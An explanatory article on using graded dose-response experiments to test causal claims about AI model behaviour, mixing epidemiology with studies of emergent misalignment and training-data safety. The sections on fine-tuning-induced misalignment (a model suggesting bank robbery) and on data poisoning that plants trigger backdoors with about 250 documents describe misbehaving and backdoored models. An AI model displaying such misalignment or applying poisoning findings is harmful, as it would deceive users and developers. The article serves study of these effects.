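# Dose-response tests of what causes an AI model's behaviour

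## Causal claims about models and the idea of a graded test

A dose-response test checks a causal claim by applying the supposed cause at several intensities and measuring whether the effect changes with it. Toxicologists and pharmacologists have long used such tests, and the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill included a dose-response gradient among the viewpoints he proposed in 1965 for judging whether an association is causal. Researchers now also run these tests on large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The supposed cause is something a developer does to a model, such as training it on faulty advice or filtering hostile text out of its training data. The effect is something the model does afterwards, such as answering a certain share of questions harmfully.

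A language model's behaviour comes from training on huge amounts of text, not from rules that someone wrote down. Any claim about why it behaves as it does therefore has to rest on comparing models, or on changing one and seeing what happens.

### Three claims that sound alike

The sentence "training on bad medical advice makes a model harmful" can mean three things. It may mean only that models with such advice in their training data give harmful answers more often than other models, which a survey of public models could show. It may mean that changing the training changes the behaviour, so that copies of one model trained with and without the bad advice would give harmful answers at different rates. Or it may mean that a particular model would not have given a particular harmful answer if it had not been trained on the bad advice.

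The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged these as rungs of a ladder, which he named association, intervention and counterfactual. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) sets out the notation. An association concerns P(Y = y | X = x), the probability of an outcome among cases where X equals x. An intervention concerns P(Y = y | do(X = x)), where "do" means that somebody forced X to equal x. The two probabilities can differ greatly, since patients who happen to take a drug may be sicker than those who don't.

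Counterfactual claims are harder to test because nobody can observe the same case both with and without the cause, but an experiment can still narrow the range of possible answers. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are harmful after training that includes bad advice, and 5% are harmful after the same training without it. At most 5 of those 20 percentage points can come from answers that would have been harmful anyway. So between three quarters and all of the harmful answers would have been harmless without the bad advice, though the experiment doesn't show which ones.

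Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, illustrate the ladder with refusal, the behaviour in which a model declines a harmful request. A classifier may be able to predict refusal from the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it runs. That is an association, and the model may not use the information the classifier found. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, that is an intervention effect for the prompts tested. Neither result shows what would have made the model refuse a particular harmful request that it complied with. Joshi and colleagues argue that showing this also requires an account of what stays fixed in the imagined alternative.

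They then tried to measure how often papers claim more than their methods can establish. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers in interpretability, the field that studies the internals of models, and rated each claim twice on the ladder, once for what the method can establish and once for what the wording asserts. The wording was higher for 53.5% of the 185 claims with a valid score, by one rung for 41.1% and by two for 12.4%. In a typical one-rung case, researchers overwrite some components, see the behaviour change and report that they have found "the circuit" for it, although other components might also produce that behaviour.

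The gap between wording and method is common, but the 53.5% figure is a very uncertain estimate of its size. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the ratings under human oversight. When Joshi and colleagues had seven models rate the same claims from identical instructions, the share with overreaching wording ranged from 34.4% (DeepSeek V3) to 65.6% (Mistral Large), and Claude Opus 4.5's own figure fell to 41.9%. All seven agreed on whether a claim overreached in fewer than half of the cases. The result also depends heavily on how single words are classified. The codebook for the raters puts "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, while the same paper's checklist for practitioners puts "X encodes Y" under association, which would remove many of the overclaims. Joshi and colleagues warn against taking the figure as a sign that the findings themselves are wrong. It also comes from papers about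 model internals, so it is weak evidence of how often people overclaim when they write about training.

### Where an experimenter can intervene

The longest stage of building a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. To intervene at this stage, an experimenter changes what the collection contains and trains a new model from scratch for every dose, which is expensive. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), varying the amount of text about AI systems that behave badly or well. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%.

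Fine-tuning is a shorter round of further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The experimenter can vary the examples or the number of training steps (small adjustments of the parameters). Much of the work on emergent misalignment happens at this stage. The term refers to broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice. When they then asked the model for ten ways to make money quickly, its first suggestion was to rob a bank.

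An experimenter can also leave the parameters alone and change the activations while the model runs. In steering, the experimenter picks a direction v in activation space, usually one that seems to correspond to some trait, and adds a multiple of it at a chosen layer, so that the activation h becomes h + αv. The multiplier α is the steering strength, and trying another dose only requires changing it. *Persona Dosing* (2026) points out that the same α can produce different amounts of a trait in different models, so the experimenter has to measure what each strength does.

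The prompt, the text a user gives the model, is the easiest thing to change. For *From Stories to Features* (2026), researchers repeated an earlier experiment in which a user reports having just taken some amount of Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous in overdose. They raised the amount from 1,000 to 9,000 mg and kept every other word the same. As the response, they measured the model's internal activations before it had written any reply.

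### The parts of a graded test

An invented experiment can introduce the vocabulary. Researchers fine-tune copies of one model on 6,000 health questions with answers, some of which are good advice and some bad. They choose five shares of bad answers and train three copies at each share. The three copies at each share differ only in the random seed, a number that determines chance details such as the order of the examples. The researchers then ask all fifteen copies the same 200 questions, none of them about health, and count the harmful answers.

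| Share of bad examples | Bad examples | Good examples | Harmful answers in the three copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 6,000 | 0%, 0%, 0.5% |
| 10% | 600 | 5,400 | 0%, 0.5%, 0.5% |
| 25% | 1,500 | 4,500 | 3%, 4%, 5.5% |
| 50% | 3,000 | 3,000 | 9%, 10.5%, 14% |
| 100% | 6,000 | 0 | 17%, 19%, 24% |

The dose is the intensity that the experimenters set, here the share of bad examples. The response is the measured behaviour, here the percentage of harmful answers. The copies trained at one dose make up an arm, and each copy is one training run. The table contains 3,000 answers from only fifteen runs. The experiment's unit of replication is the run, because chance variation in a run can affect all its answers.

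Plotting the response against the dose gives the dose-response curve. This one is monotonic, meaning that the average never turns back as the dose rises. It has a threshold somewhere between 10% and 25%, below which nothing measurable happens, and it shows no plateau, the level beyond which more dose adds nothing. (Whether a rise like this could be chance is a job for trend tests.)

The measured response depends partly on how it is measured. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), reported rates of emergent misalignment depend on the fine-tuning data, the model and the training set-up, as well as the choice of judge and scoring threshold. The judge is usually another language model that grades the answers. A rate of 20% in one experiment may therefore not represent the same amount of misalignment as 20% in another. Arms within one experiment are comparable when the questions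 and the judge are held fixed.

In the invented experiment, the 0% arm was also fine-tuned on 6,000 examples, all of them good. It is a placebo arm because it gets an intervention of equal size without the ingredient under test. The original model is a different comparison because it has had no fine-tuning, and fine-tuning can shift behaviour whatever the data. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after five to ten steps on harmless text written by people. Their main experiments had placebo arms trained on correct advice instead of incorrect advice, and these did not become misaligned. Steering studies can use similar controls. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) plots its doses next to a baseline with no injection and an arm with an active-control injection.

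Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran something very close to the invented experiment on GPT-4o, with five shares of incorrect examples from 10% to 90%, 6,000 examples per run and three seeds. The zero point on their curves is GPT-4o without any fine-tuning, so the step from 0% to 10% introduces both fine-tuning and incorrect examples. The paper also gives conflicting descriptions of what small doses do. According to the abstract, 10–25% incorrect data badly damages performance in the subject being taught but does not affect moral alignment. According to the results section, it has insignificant effects on both, and according to the discussion, it raises dangerous and misaligned outputs by an order of magnitude. A placebo arm would not have resolved all of these conflicts, but it would have shown how much of the change from the original model comes from fine-tuning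 itself.

Other designs avoid the problem. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) injected examples of bad behaviour into realistic training collections at 10%, 25% and 50%, and also fine-tuned on the clean collections, so it has a true zero dose.

### Why setting the dose is not enough

In a survey of public models, those with a lot of bad training data might come mostly from careless developers, who also skimp on safety training. Carelessness would then produce both the bad data and the harmful answers, so the two would be correlated even if the data had no effect on the answers. This is confounding, in which an outside factor influences both the supposed cause and the effect. An experimenter removes confounding by setting the dose, because all the copies start out as the same model and nothing about a copy influences which dose it gets.

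The experimenter does not remove the factors that change with the dose because of how the doses are constructed. The two middle columns of the table show that going from 50% to 100% adds 3,000 bad examples and removes 3,000 good ones, so the rise in harmful answers could come from either change or both. A treatment made of several changes that happen together is called a bundled treatment.

When a mixture has a fixed size, the loss of good examples may explain part of the dose-response curve. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect data, keeping the total at 6,000 examples, and saw misalignment at 25% incorrect data for health advice and at 75% for code. In a separate experiment, they took a model that insecure code had already made misaligned and trained it on secure code. The misalignment had almost gone within 35 steps of four examples each, so good examples seem to counteract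 it quite strongly, at least when they come last.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models on a constant amount of clean web text and added posts from the forum 4chan on top, from 0% to 25% of the mixture. They kept the clean text constant so that a loss of it could not explain the results. However, total training text grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the models with the most toxic text had also had the most training.

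This choice is unavoidable because the total number of examples, N, is the sum of b bad examples and g good ones, so raising b means lowering g or raising N. In the invented experiment, one pass through 6,000 examples in batches of four takes 1,500 training steps. Adding 6,000 bad examples to 6,000 good ones raises that to 3,000 steps. Researchers can run one series with g fixed and another with N fixed, then see whether the curves agree. Or they can hold both g and N constant by replacing neutral filler with bad examples, which works as long as the filler is inert.

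A bundled comparison still estimates something, and the theory of multiple versions of treatment, which *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) applies to psychological and social measures, specifies what. "25% bad" could mean 1,500 bad examples among 6,000, or 2,000 bad examples on top of 6,000 good ones. These are two versions, k, of the same nominal dose a, and each has its own expected outcome E[Y_k]. If nothing confounds the comparison, the average response at that dose is

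E[Y | a] = Σ_k E[Y_k] · P(k | a),

the outcomes of the versions weighted by how often each occurred in the experiment. If every run used the first version, the curve describes the first version only. The effect is causal, but crediting it to the bad examples alone takes a further argument. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Inference with Complex Treatments*, review methods for graded treatments and for bundled ones under separate headings; a share of training data is both.

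Bundling can also occur in steering directions and prompts, as it does in training data. A steering direction may carry several concepts at once, as Joshi and colleagues note, and raising α then raises all of them. In the Tylenol prompt, a larger dose is also a larger number. To control for this, *From Stories to Features* used a parallel prompt in which a step count rose from 1,000 to 9,000, and subtracted the resulting change from the average change for the drugs.

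## What a gradient adds to a comparison with and without the intervention

The researchers in the invented experiment could have trained their models at just two doses. On average, the copies gave harmful answers 0.2% of the time when trained with no bad examples and 20% of the time when trained with only bad examples. Because the researchers set the doses themselves, that difference alone is decent evidence that the training changed the behaviour. The three doses in between took nine of the fifteen runs, and they are worth including only if they help to rule out an explanation that the two end points leave open.

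### The argument and the premise it depends on

Call the supposed cause C and the behaviour B. The argument from a gradient to a cause then has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If C causes B by the stated route, more C should change B in a predicted direction.
2. B changed in that direction as C increased.
3. The rival explanations predict something else.
4. So C probably causes B.

Premises 1 and 2 would also hold if something else that increases with C were causing B. The inference therefore depends on premise 3, which is easy to leave unstated because it requires listing the rival explanations and working out what curve each predicts.

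A dispute over oestrogen shows how much those predictions matter. Women who took replacement oestrogen had a considerably higher risk of endometrial cancer, a cancer of the lining of the womb. Rothman and Greenland (2005) recount in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* that Horwitz and Feinstein proposed that the hormone only led to the detection of existing cancers, because it caused bleeding that sent women to a doctor, who found the cancer early. If oestrogen caused the cancer, the risk should increase with the dose, frequency and duration of use. If it only led to detection, the risk should be highest in women who had used it briefly, because the bleeding tends to start soon after use begins. The association was the same in short-term and long-term users, which ruled out detection as the explanation for all but a small fraction of the cases. The flat result didn't match the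 rise that the causal theory predicted either, but it was informative because the detection theory predicted a fall.

Premise 1 includes the words "by the stated route" because different causal theories predict different curves. A researcher who thinks each bad example shifts a model slightly should expect a steady rise, while one who thinks the model switches to a different character after seeing enough of them should expect a jump. Höfler (2005), in *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality*, notes that only some theories imply a gradient. A researcher who sees the curve first can nearly always find a route that fits it. Höfler also endorses a point by the statisticians Cox and Wermuth, that a relationship predicted in advance is much more convincing than one explained afterwards.

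### The argument in symbols

Let Y_i(d) be the share of harmful answers that training run i would give if the researchers trained it at dose d. Every run has one such potential response for each dose, but the researchers only ever observe the one for the dose they used. Averaging over runs gives the curve they want to know:

m(d) = E[Y(d)].

The causal effect of moving from dose d to dose d′ is m(d′) − m(d). Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, use the same notation for decisions developers make when building language models. They write Y(a) for the outcome under choice a. One of their examples of a choice is the proportions of different sources in the pretraining data.

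A test with two arms estimates one difference, here 19.8 percentage points. The five arms of the invented experiment give four, one for each step up in dose: 0.2, 3.8, 7.0 and 8.8 points. Höfler notes that, in general, a theory has to predict k − 1 causal differences when there are k doses. A gradient is therefore a harder test to pass than a simple comparison, so passing it is more informative.

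A gradient also gives the researchers more chances to go wrong, because the difference between each pair of adjacent doses has to be free of bias, and one biased difference can be enough to make a sound theory look false. If each difference had a 10% chance of being biased, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one biased difference would be 34% with five doses and 57% with nine.

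The notation also requires each dose to have one meaning. Y_i(25%) isn't a single number if "25% bad" can refer to two different recipes. Rothman and Greenland make the same objection to "smoking", which they consider too imprecise to name a cause until somebody specifies the type of smoke, the filter, how people inhale, when they started and how long they continued. Imprecision distorts a gradient most when the meaning of the dose changes along the scale. If the researchers ran out of mildly bad advice and filled the 50% and 100% arms with dangerous advice, the curve would rise partly because the advice got worse, and the plot wouldn't show this.

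### Hill's biological gradient

The best-known statement of the argument comes from Hill's *The Environment and Disease*, a lecture he gave to the Royal Society of Medicine in January 1965. Hill asked how doctors can go from observing an association, say between a dust and a lung disease, to concluding that it is causal. For him, the decisive question was whether the disease would become more or less frequent if somebody changed the environment. He offered nine viewpoints from which to study an association, and the fifth was the "biological gradient, or dose-response curve".

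Hill's example was lung cancer. Among doctors who did not smoke, the yearly death rate from the disease was 0.07 per 1,000. It was 0.57 among those who smoked 1–14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 at 15–24 a day and 2.27 at 25 or more. Hill thought that this steady rise added "a very great deal" to the fact that smokers died of lung cancer more often. If the light smokers had died at a higher rate than the heavy ones, smoking might still have been the cause, but the explanation would have had to be much more complicated.

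Suppose smoking is harmless and some unnoticed trait multiplies the death rate from lung cancer by 100. If 1% of non-smokers have the trait, then about 15% of light smokers, 39% of the middle group and 64% of heavy smokers must have it to produce Hill's figures. The trait could explain a simple comparison of smokers with non-smokers just by being much more common in smokers, but to explain the gradient it must also become more common with every step up in daily cigarettes. Hill argued that anything so closely tied to the amount people smoke should be easy to detect, and that a critic who can't name it has no real objection.

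Bradford Hill said that his viewpoints could only help people decide whether any other answer was "equally, or more, likely than cause and effect". He said that none of them could give indisputable evidence for or against a cause, and that none was essential. Many of his readers later claimed more for them than he did.

### How much a gradient counts against each rival

Hill's question can be expressed numerically as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result under one explanation divided by its probability under another. By Bayes' rule, the odds someone should give the first explanation over the second after seeing the result are their earlier odds multiplied by this ratio.

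Imagine a second team that uses no good advice at all. It fine-tunes copies of a model on 600, 1,500, 3,000 or 6,000 pieces of bad advice, leaves some copies without fine-tuning as the zero dose, and finds that harmful answers rise at every step. There are three candidate explanations. The bad advice may cause the harmful answers, the rise may be chance, or any extra fine-tuning may have this effect, whatever the data. Suppose a gradient has a probability of 0.8 if the bad advice is the cause, 0.05 if only chance is at work and 0.7 if any extra fine-tuning does this. (All the probabilities in this example are invented.)

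The likelihood ratio of the causal claim to chance is 0.8 / 0.05 = 16, and its ratio to the fine-tuning explanation is 0.8 / 0.7, or about 1.1. The gradient is therefore strong evidence against chance but almost no evidence against the fine-tuning explanation. Someone who started with equal confidence in all three would now consider the causal claim much more likely than chance, but only slightly more likely than the fine-tuning explanation.

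| Explanation | Probability of a gradient | Confidence before | After the gradient | After flat placebo arms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The bad advice is the cause | 0.8 | 33% | 52% | 86% |
| Chance | 0.05 | 33% | 3% | 5% |
| Any extra fine-tuning does this | 0.7 | 33% | 45% | 8% |

The gradient raised confidence in the fine-tuning explanation from 33% to 45%, because that explanation predicted a gradient too. Extra doses or runs would not help much, since they would only confirm a curve that both explanations predict.

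A placebo arm of equal size at each dose would help. The team fine-tunes further copies of the model on 600, 1,500, 3,000 or 6,000 pieces of good advice and checks whether harmful answers also rise there. Suppose the placebo curve has a 0.9 probability of staying flat if the bad advice is the cause, the same probability if the original rise was due to chance, and a 0.1 probability if any extra fine-tuning increases harmful answers. A flat curve then favours the causal claim over the fine-tuning explanation by a further factor of 9. This produces the last column of the table, provided the two results are independent under each explanation.

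The figure of 0.7 depends on this team's design, in which more bad advice always means more fine-tuning. In the original fifteen-run experiment, every copy had 6,000 examples, so if the amount of fine-tuning were the cause, the curve would be flat. The probability of a gradient under that explanation might then be 0.05, and the same curve would be much stronger evidence against it, with a likelihood ratio of 16 instead of 1.1.

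Intermediate doses can test some rival explanations that the two end points can't. In the GPT-4o study by Ouyang and colleagues, the zero point was the model without any fine-tuning, so someone could object that any fine-tuning unsettles the model and that the incorrect examples are irrelevant. If that were so, we would expect a jump between 0% and 10% and a level line from there to 90%, since all the fine-tuned arms had 6,000 examples. Comparing only 0% with 90% could not test this objection, but a rise within the fine-tuned arms would count heavily against it.

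The 0.8 probability of a rise depends on how precisely the researchers state their claim. If they had said only that bad advice affects harmfulness in some way, a falling or hump-shaped curve would have fitted the claim as well as a rising one. The probability of a rise might then have been 0.3, which would lower the ratio to chance from 16 to 6.

### Causes without gradients, gradients without causes

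A cause need not produce a gradient. Some causes have an effect only above a threshold, and Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, give allergens as an example. Others reach a ceiling. Höfler cites inhaled corticosteroids, which presumably improve lung function in people with asthma, although researchers found no dose-response relationship. If every dose in a study is already on the plateau, the curve is flat however effective the drug is. Either problem can occur in a language model. Wang and colleagues saw no misalignment from incorrect code until it made up 75% of the mixture, so a test that stopped at 50% would have missed the effect. Dose-response curves can also reverse direction. A missing gradient is therefore evidence against a claim only to the extent that the claim implies one over the doses tested.

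A gradient can also appear without the cause. Shimonovich and colleagues use a deliberately simplified example in which people drink more alcohol where housing is overcrowded, and overcrowding also spreads tuberculosis. Suppose that people who take a drinks a week live, on average, with a level of crowding equal to c₀ + c₁a. Suppose also that the risk of tuberculosis is r₀ + r₁ × crowding, with no contribution from alcohol. The average risk among people who take a drinks is then

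E[Y | A = a] = r₀ + r₁c₀ + r₁c₁a,

which is a straight line with slope r₁c₁. The causal curve m(a) is flat, because changing how much people drink would not change where they live. The survey would nevertheless show a perfect gradient.

It is hard to judge from general principles how often this happens. In a 2003 paper, the statistician Paul Rosenbaum asked whether a dose-response relationship reduces sensitivity to hidden bias, meaning bias from factors that nobody measured. He concluded that it may or may not, and that researchers can find out with a sensitivity analysis of their own data. Such an analysis calculates how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to explain the result away, much like the arithmetic above on the unnoticed trait in smokers. In *Design sensitivity in observational studies*, Rosenbaum (2004) observed that the usual advice to look for a dose-response relationship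 is informal and qualitative. He proposed a number, design sensitivity, to measure how much such a strategy helps to tell causal effects from hidden biases.

The smoking figures suggest why the answer varies. To account for the heavy smokers' figures alone, a trait would have to be 64 times as common among them as among non-smokers. The lighter smokers' figures don't raise that ratio, but they mean the trait must also become more common as the number of cigarettes rises. That may be unlikely for a genetic quirk, but a habit that tends to go with smoking, such as drinking, could easily follow that pattern.

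Some official methods nevertheless give fixed credit for a gradient. In GRADE, the system most widely used to rate the certainty of medical evidence, non-randomised studies start at "low", and reviewers can raise them by one level for a dose-response gradient. Shimonovich and colleagues doubt this reasoning because confounding can so easily produce a gradient. Savitz, Pearce and Rothman (2025), in *Hill’s Considerations Are Not Causal Criteria*, object more broadly to scoring Hill's list as a set of criteria and adding up the results, because no algorithm can produce a causal conclusion. They regard strength of association and dose-response gradients as indirect hints about bias, and prefer quantitative bias analysis, which directly estimates how much confounding and other errors could have contributed. In their view, a causal explanation gains acceptance gradually, by surviving challenges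 from competing explanations.

Their objection to the checklist doesn't undermine the four-step argument, because premise 3 is that kind of challenge from competing explanations. The objection does mean that a study should never earn a fixed number of points for finding a gradient. For example, the same curve gave likelihood ratios of 16 and 1.1.

### Which objections lapse when the experimenter assigns the dose

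Most of these objections come from fields in which people choose their own doses. Random assignment breaks the link between the dose and everything that came before it. In the tuberculosis example, it would set c₁ to zero, because people told to drink a lot would live in the same housing, on average, as people told to drink a little. The survey average E[Y | A = a] would then equal m(a), and the false gradient would disappear. Random assignment also removes hidden bias in who gets which dose, and reverse causation, in which the outcome influences the dose. Höfler therefore considers randomised trials particularly useful for dose-response questions. Experiments on copies of one model have the same advantage.

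That advantage does not extend to everything developers know about their models. Frauen and colleagues point out that developers often rely on logs of past decisions that were not randomised. In their example, a router, a program that sends each user's question to one of several models, passes the harder questions to the larger model, so the logs may make that model look worse than the smaller one. Training data raises a similar difficulty. Developers can rarely retrain a model for every candidate mixture of data sources, so Frauen and colleagues suggest learning to predict performance from the proportions of the sources, with statistical methods for graded treatments. Such predictions form a dose-response curve, but the confounding objection applies in full if developers chose the mixtures behind it for their own reasons rather than at random.

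Assigning doses does not remove thresholds and ceilings, because they are part of the causal curve itself, but an experimenter can add doses where the curve might bend. Randomisation can also leave groups unequal by chance, especially in small samples, as Höfler warns, and three training runs per dose is a very small sample.

Assignment also doesn't protect against a faulty measurement. Frauen and colleagues describe a judge model that is biased towards long responses. Without unbiased human labels, judging more responses only gives a more precise estimate of the biased score. Such a bias can also produce a gradient. Suppose a judge tends to rate longer answers as more harmful, and each increase in bad examples makes a model's answers longer. Measured harm would rise with the dose even if the advice in the answers stayed equally safe. Frauen and colleagues recommend combining the judge's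 many ratings with a small sample of human ones. For a dose-response test, that sample should cover every dose, because the size of the bias may change with the dose.

Finally, assigning the dose does not show which part of a bundled treatment causes the effect. If only the amount of fine-tuning matters, the second team's harmful answers will still rise with the dose, for the same mathematical reason that tuberculosis rose with drinking. Steering studies face the same problem, because stronger steering also disturbs the model more. Steering in a random direction with equal strength can serve as the placebo.

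## Measuring the dose when the intervention is training data

The fifteen-run experiment set the dose as a share of the data, but every copy had 6,000 examples, so each share was also a fixed number. The 25% arm had 1,500 bad examples, and the curve would look the same plotted in either unit. The choice of unit matters when somebody applies the result to a dataset of a different size. Among 60,000 examples, 1,500 bad ones are only 2.5%. If the effect depends on the share, they should do nothing measurable, because the threshold was above 10%. If it depends on the number, they should still make about 4% of the answers harmful.

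The same ambiguity affects pretraining collections. A set of 250 documents makes up 0.025% of one million documents and 0.0025% of ten million. Measured by share, the dose has fallen tenfold, and measured by number, it hasn't changed. Finding out which unit matters takes collections of at least two sizes:

| | Among 1 million documents | Among 10 million documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 bad documents | 0.025% | 0.0025% |
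| 2,500 bad documents | 0.25% | 0.025% |

The two arms at 0.025% should behave alike if only the share matters, while the two arms in each row should behave alike if only the number matters. An experiment with a single column can't distinguish these theories, however many doses it has.

There are other candidates. Researchers can count tokens, which gives long documents more weight, or exposures, meaning how many times the model sees a bad example when training goes through the data repeatedly. They can record when in training the examples appear, or how strict a filter was. (Steering strength has unit problems of its own.)

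### A fixed number of documents

The clearest case for counting documents comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker slips documents into the training data to give the model a hidden behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. In their main experiment, the trigger made the model produce gibberish.

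"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" reports an experiment with 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, pretrained on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, with three seeds for each combination. At every size, 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor, and 100 were not. Because larger models need more training text, those 250 documents (about 420,000 tokens) made up 0.0035% of the usual amount for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a share about 22 times smaller.

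Model size grew along with the data in this comparison, so two effects could have cancelled out. Extra clean text might weaken the effect of the poison, while larger models might learn it from fewer examples. Souly and colleagues partly tested this by training their two smallest model sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They also fine-tuned one model of 8 billion parameters with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. The number of poisoned examples still mattered far more than their share of the data, so cancellation can't fully explain the result.

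But the number of documents may only be a stand-in for the number of training steps that include poison. In a smaller experiment, models needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained many of them. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of steps with poison, and packing the examples into fewer batches leaves fewer such steps. Further training on clean text also weakened the backdoor, so the effect of a given number of documents depends on what the model is trained on afterwards.

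### A fixed share of images

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion for a different behaviour. They trained a text-to-image model on datasets with different shares of unsafe images, such as those showing violence or nudity. Each trained model generated 10,000 pictures, 9,000 of them from adversarial prompts, which aim to draw out unsafe content. They used a classifier called LlavaGuard to assess the pictures. In a second series, they added a model trained with 0.6% unsafe images, retrained three of the others and assessed 4,000 pictures per model.

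| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe training images | Unsafe outputs, main series | Unsafe outputs, second series |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 16.6% | 15.6% |
| 0.6% | 48,000 | – | 18.4% |
| 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% | 20.0% |
| 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% | – |
| 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% | 25.4% |

Unsafe outputs rose with every increase in dose, but very little after 5%. The entire rise came from the adversarial prompts. On the 1,000 ordinary prompts, about 1% of each model's pictures were unsafe, so a test with only ordinary prompts would have shown no effect.

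To separate the effect of the share of unsafe images from that of their number, Friedrich and colleagues put the 96,000 unsafe images from the 1.2% arm in a collection of 1 million images instead of 8 million. The share rose to 9.6%, and unsafe outputs rose from 20.6% to 26.2%, almost the same as in the full-size arm at 9.6%. They also kept the share at 1.2% and shrank the collection. With 1 million images, 12,000 of them unsafe, the rate of unsafe outputs was 21.5%, which was not significantly different from 20.6%. With 100,000 images, 1,200 of them unsafe, it was 23.5%. The models trained on these smaller collections were no safer, although a theory based on the number of unsafe images predicts that they would be.

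At full size, the two highest doses differed from the others in the mix of unsafe images as well as the number. To reach those doses, the researchers had to duplicate unsafe images, and they drew the duplicates equally from nine categories, even though weapons alone made up 37.5% of the original unsafe images. The smaller collection with 96,000 unsafe images is also evidence that this change mattered little, because it had the original mix and no duplicates, and its result was only 0.2 points lower.

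Exposure is harder to rule out. Every model in the main series trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 256 images, so it saw 25.6 million images, counting repeats, whatever the size of its collection. At a share of 1.2%, about 310,000 of these were unsafe, whether the collection contained 96,000 different unsafe images or 1,200. At 9.6%, about 2.5 million were unsafe. Because exposure is the share multiplied by 25.6 million, the effects of exposure and share can't be separated in the main series.

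Friedrich and colleagues therefore trained the 0.6% model for another 100,000 steps, which doubled its exposure to about the level of the 1.2% model. Its rate of unsafe outputs rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%, compared with 20.0% for the 1.2% model. The difference of 1.2 points is weak evidence that share matters more than exposure, since each rate has a standard error of about 0.6 points and the longer run used one seed. The checkpoints are stronger evidence, because the rate stayed between 18.0% and 18.9% at every one from 112,500 steps onwards, with no visible effect from extra exposure at the same share.

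The results for text and images may be consistent. A model learns to match its training data, so its behaviour may depend on the share of bad examples among those that resemble the prompt. Ordinary web pages don't contain the trigger, so the poisoned documents make up all of the text that does, however large the collection is. Unsafe pictures of people, however, are mixed with safe ones, so their share falls as more safe ones are added. Neither study tested this explanation, but if it is right, researchers should calculate the share within the relevant part of the data. Broad harmfulness after fine-tuning probably follows the image pattern, given how quickly training on secure code reversed it in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

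### Timing and amount

A model can also see the same kind of data early or late in training. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Their safety data included harmful web text that another model had rewritten to explain the dangers, and examples of refusals. One model saw this data from the start, another after 20% of the tokens and a third after 60%. The second and third saw only safe text until then. A fourth model saw only safe text throughout, without the safety data.

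This design changes the amount along with the timing. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that safety data makes up 10% of the text from the moment it is introduced:

| Start of safety data | Tokens remaining | Safety data seen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 600 billion | 60 billion |
| 20% | 480 billion | 48 billion |
| 60% | 240 billion | 24 billion |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

Under ordinary text generation, the models that started getting safety data after 20% or 60% of training were the safest before any fine-tuning, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. SafeBeam, a method that generates several possible continuations and discards those likely to be harmful, instead worked best when the safety data was there from the start. It relies on a special tag that the researchers had put in harmful training text.

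Sam and colleagues acknowledge that some of their models saw more safety data than others. They argue that timing must matter as well as quantity, because more safety data did not consistently make models safer. This result rules out the theory that more is always better, but there could still be a best amount. The safest models started safety data after 20–60% of training, and those same models saw 24–48 billion tokens of it, so either the timing or the amount could explain why they were safest.

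A cleaner test would keep the amount of safety data fixed and vary when the model trains on it. In the simplified example, one model could train on 24 billion tokens of safety data during the first 40% of training, another during the middle 40% and a third during the last 40%. Any difference between the models would then come from timing, which includes how much other text follows the safety data. A separate series of training runs could vary the amount within a single window.

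### What a filter counts as zero

When researchers filter training data and retrain a model to test a zero dose, they remove only the examples that their classifier flags. LlavaGuard flagged 1.2% of the unmodified image collection, while three other safety classifiers flagged 1.7%, 2.4% and 12.8% of the same images. The "0%" arm contained no images that LlavaGuard flagged, but 14.7% of its images were flagged by at least one of the other classifiers. The measured dose, including what counts as zero, therefore depends on the classifier.

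The model from the 0% arm still produced 16.6% unsafe pictures, possibly because LlavaGuard had missed too many unsafe training images. To test this, Friedrich and colleagues trained a new model on only images that all four classifiers had passed, and the rate fell to 13.6%. Because the stricter filter also left fewer images, they compared models trained on 769,000 images each. The rate was 13.8% with the stricter filter and 15.3% with LlavaGuard alone. Missed images therefore seem to explain a few percentage points at most, unless all four classifiers miss the same unsafe images.

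A model trained on 1.5 million real images, filtered by LlavaGuard, produced 23.1% unsafe outputs, more than the model trained on generated images. This suggests that the use of generated training images doesn't explain the unsafe outputs. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the model can compose unsafe pictures from elements that are harmless separately.

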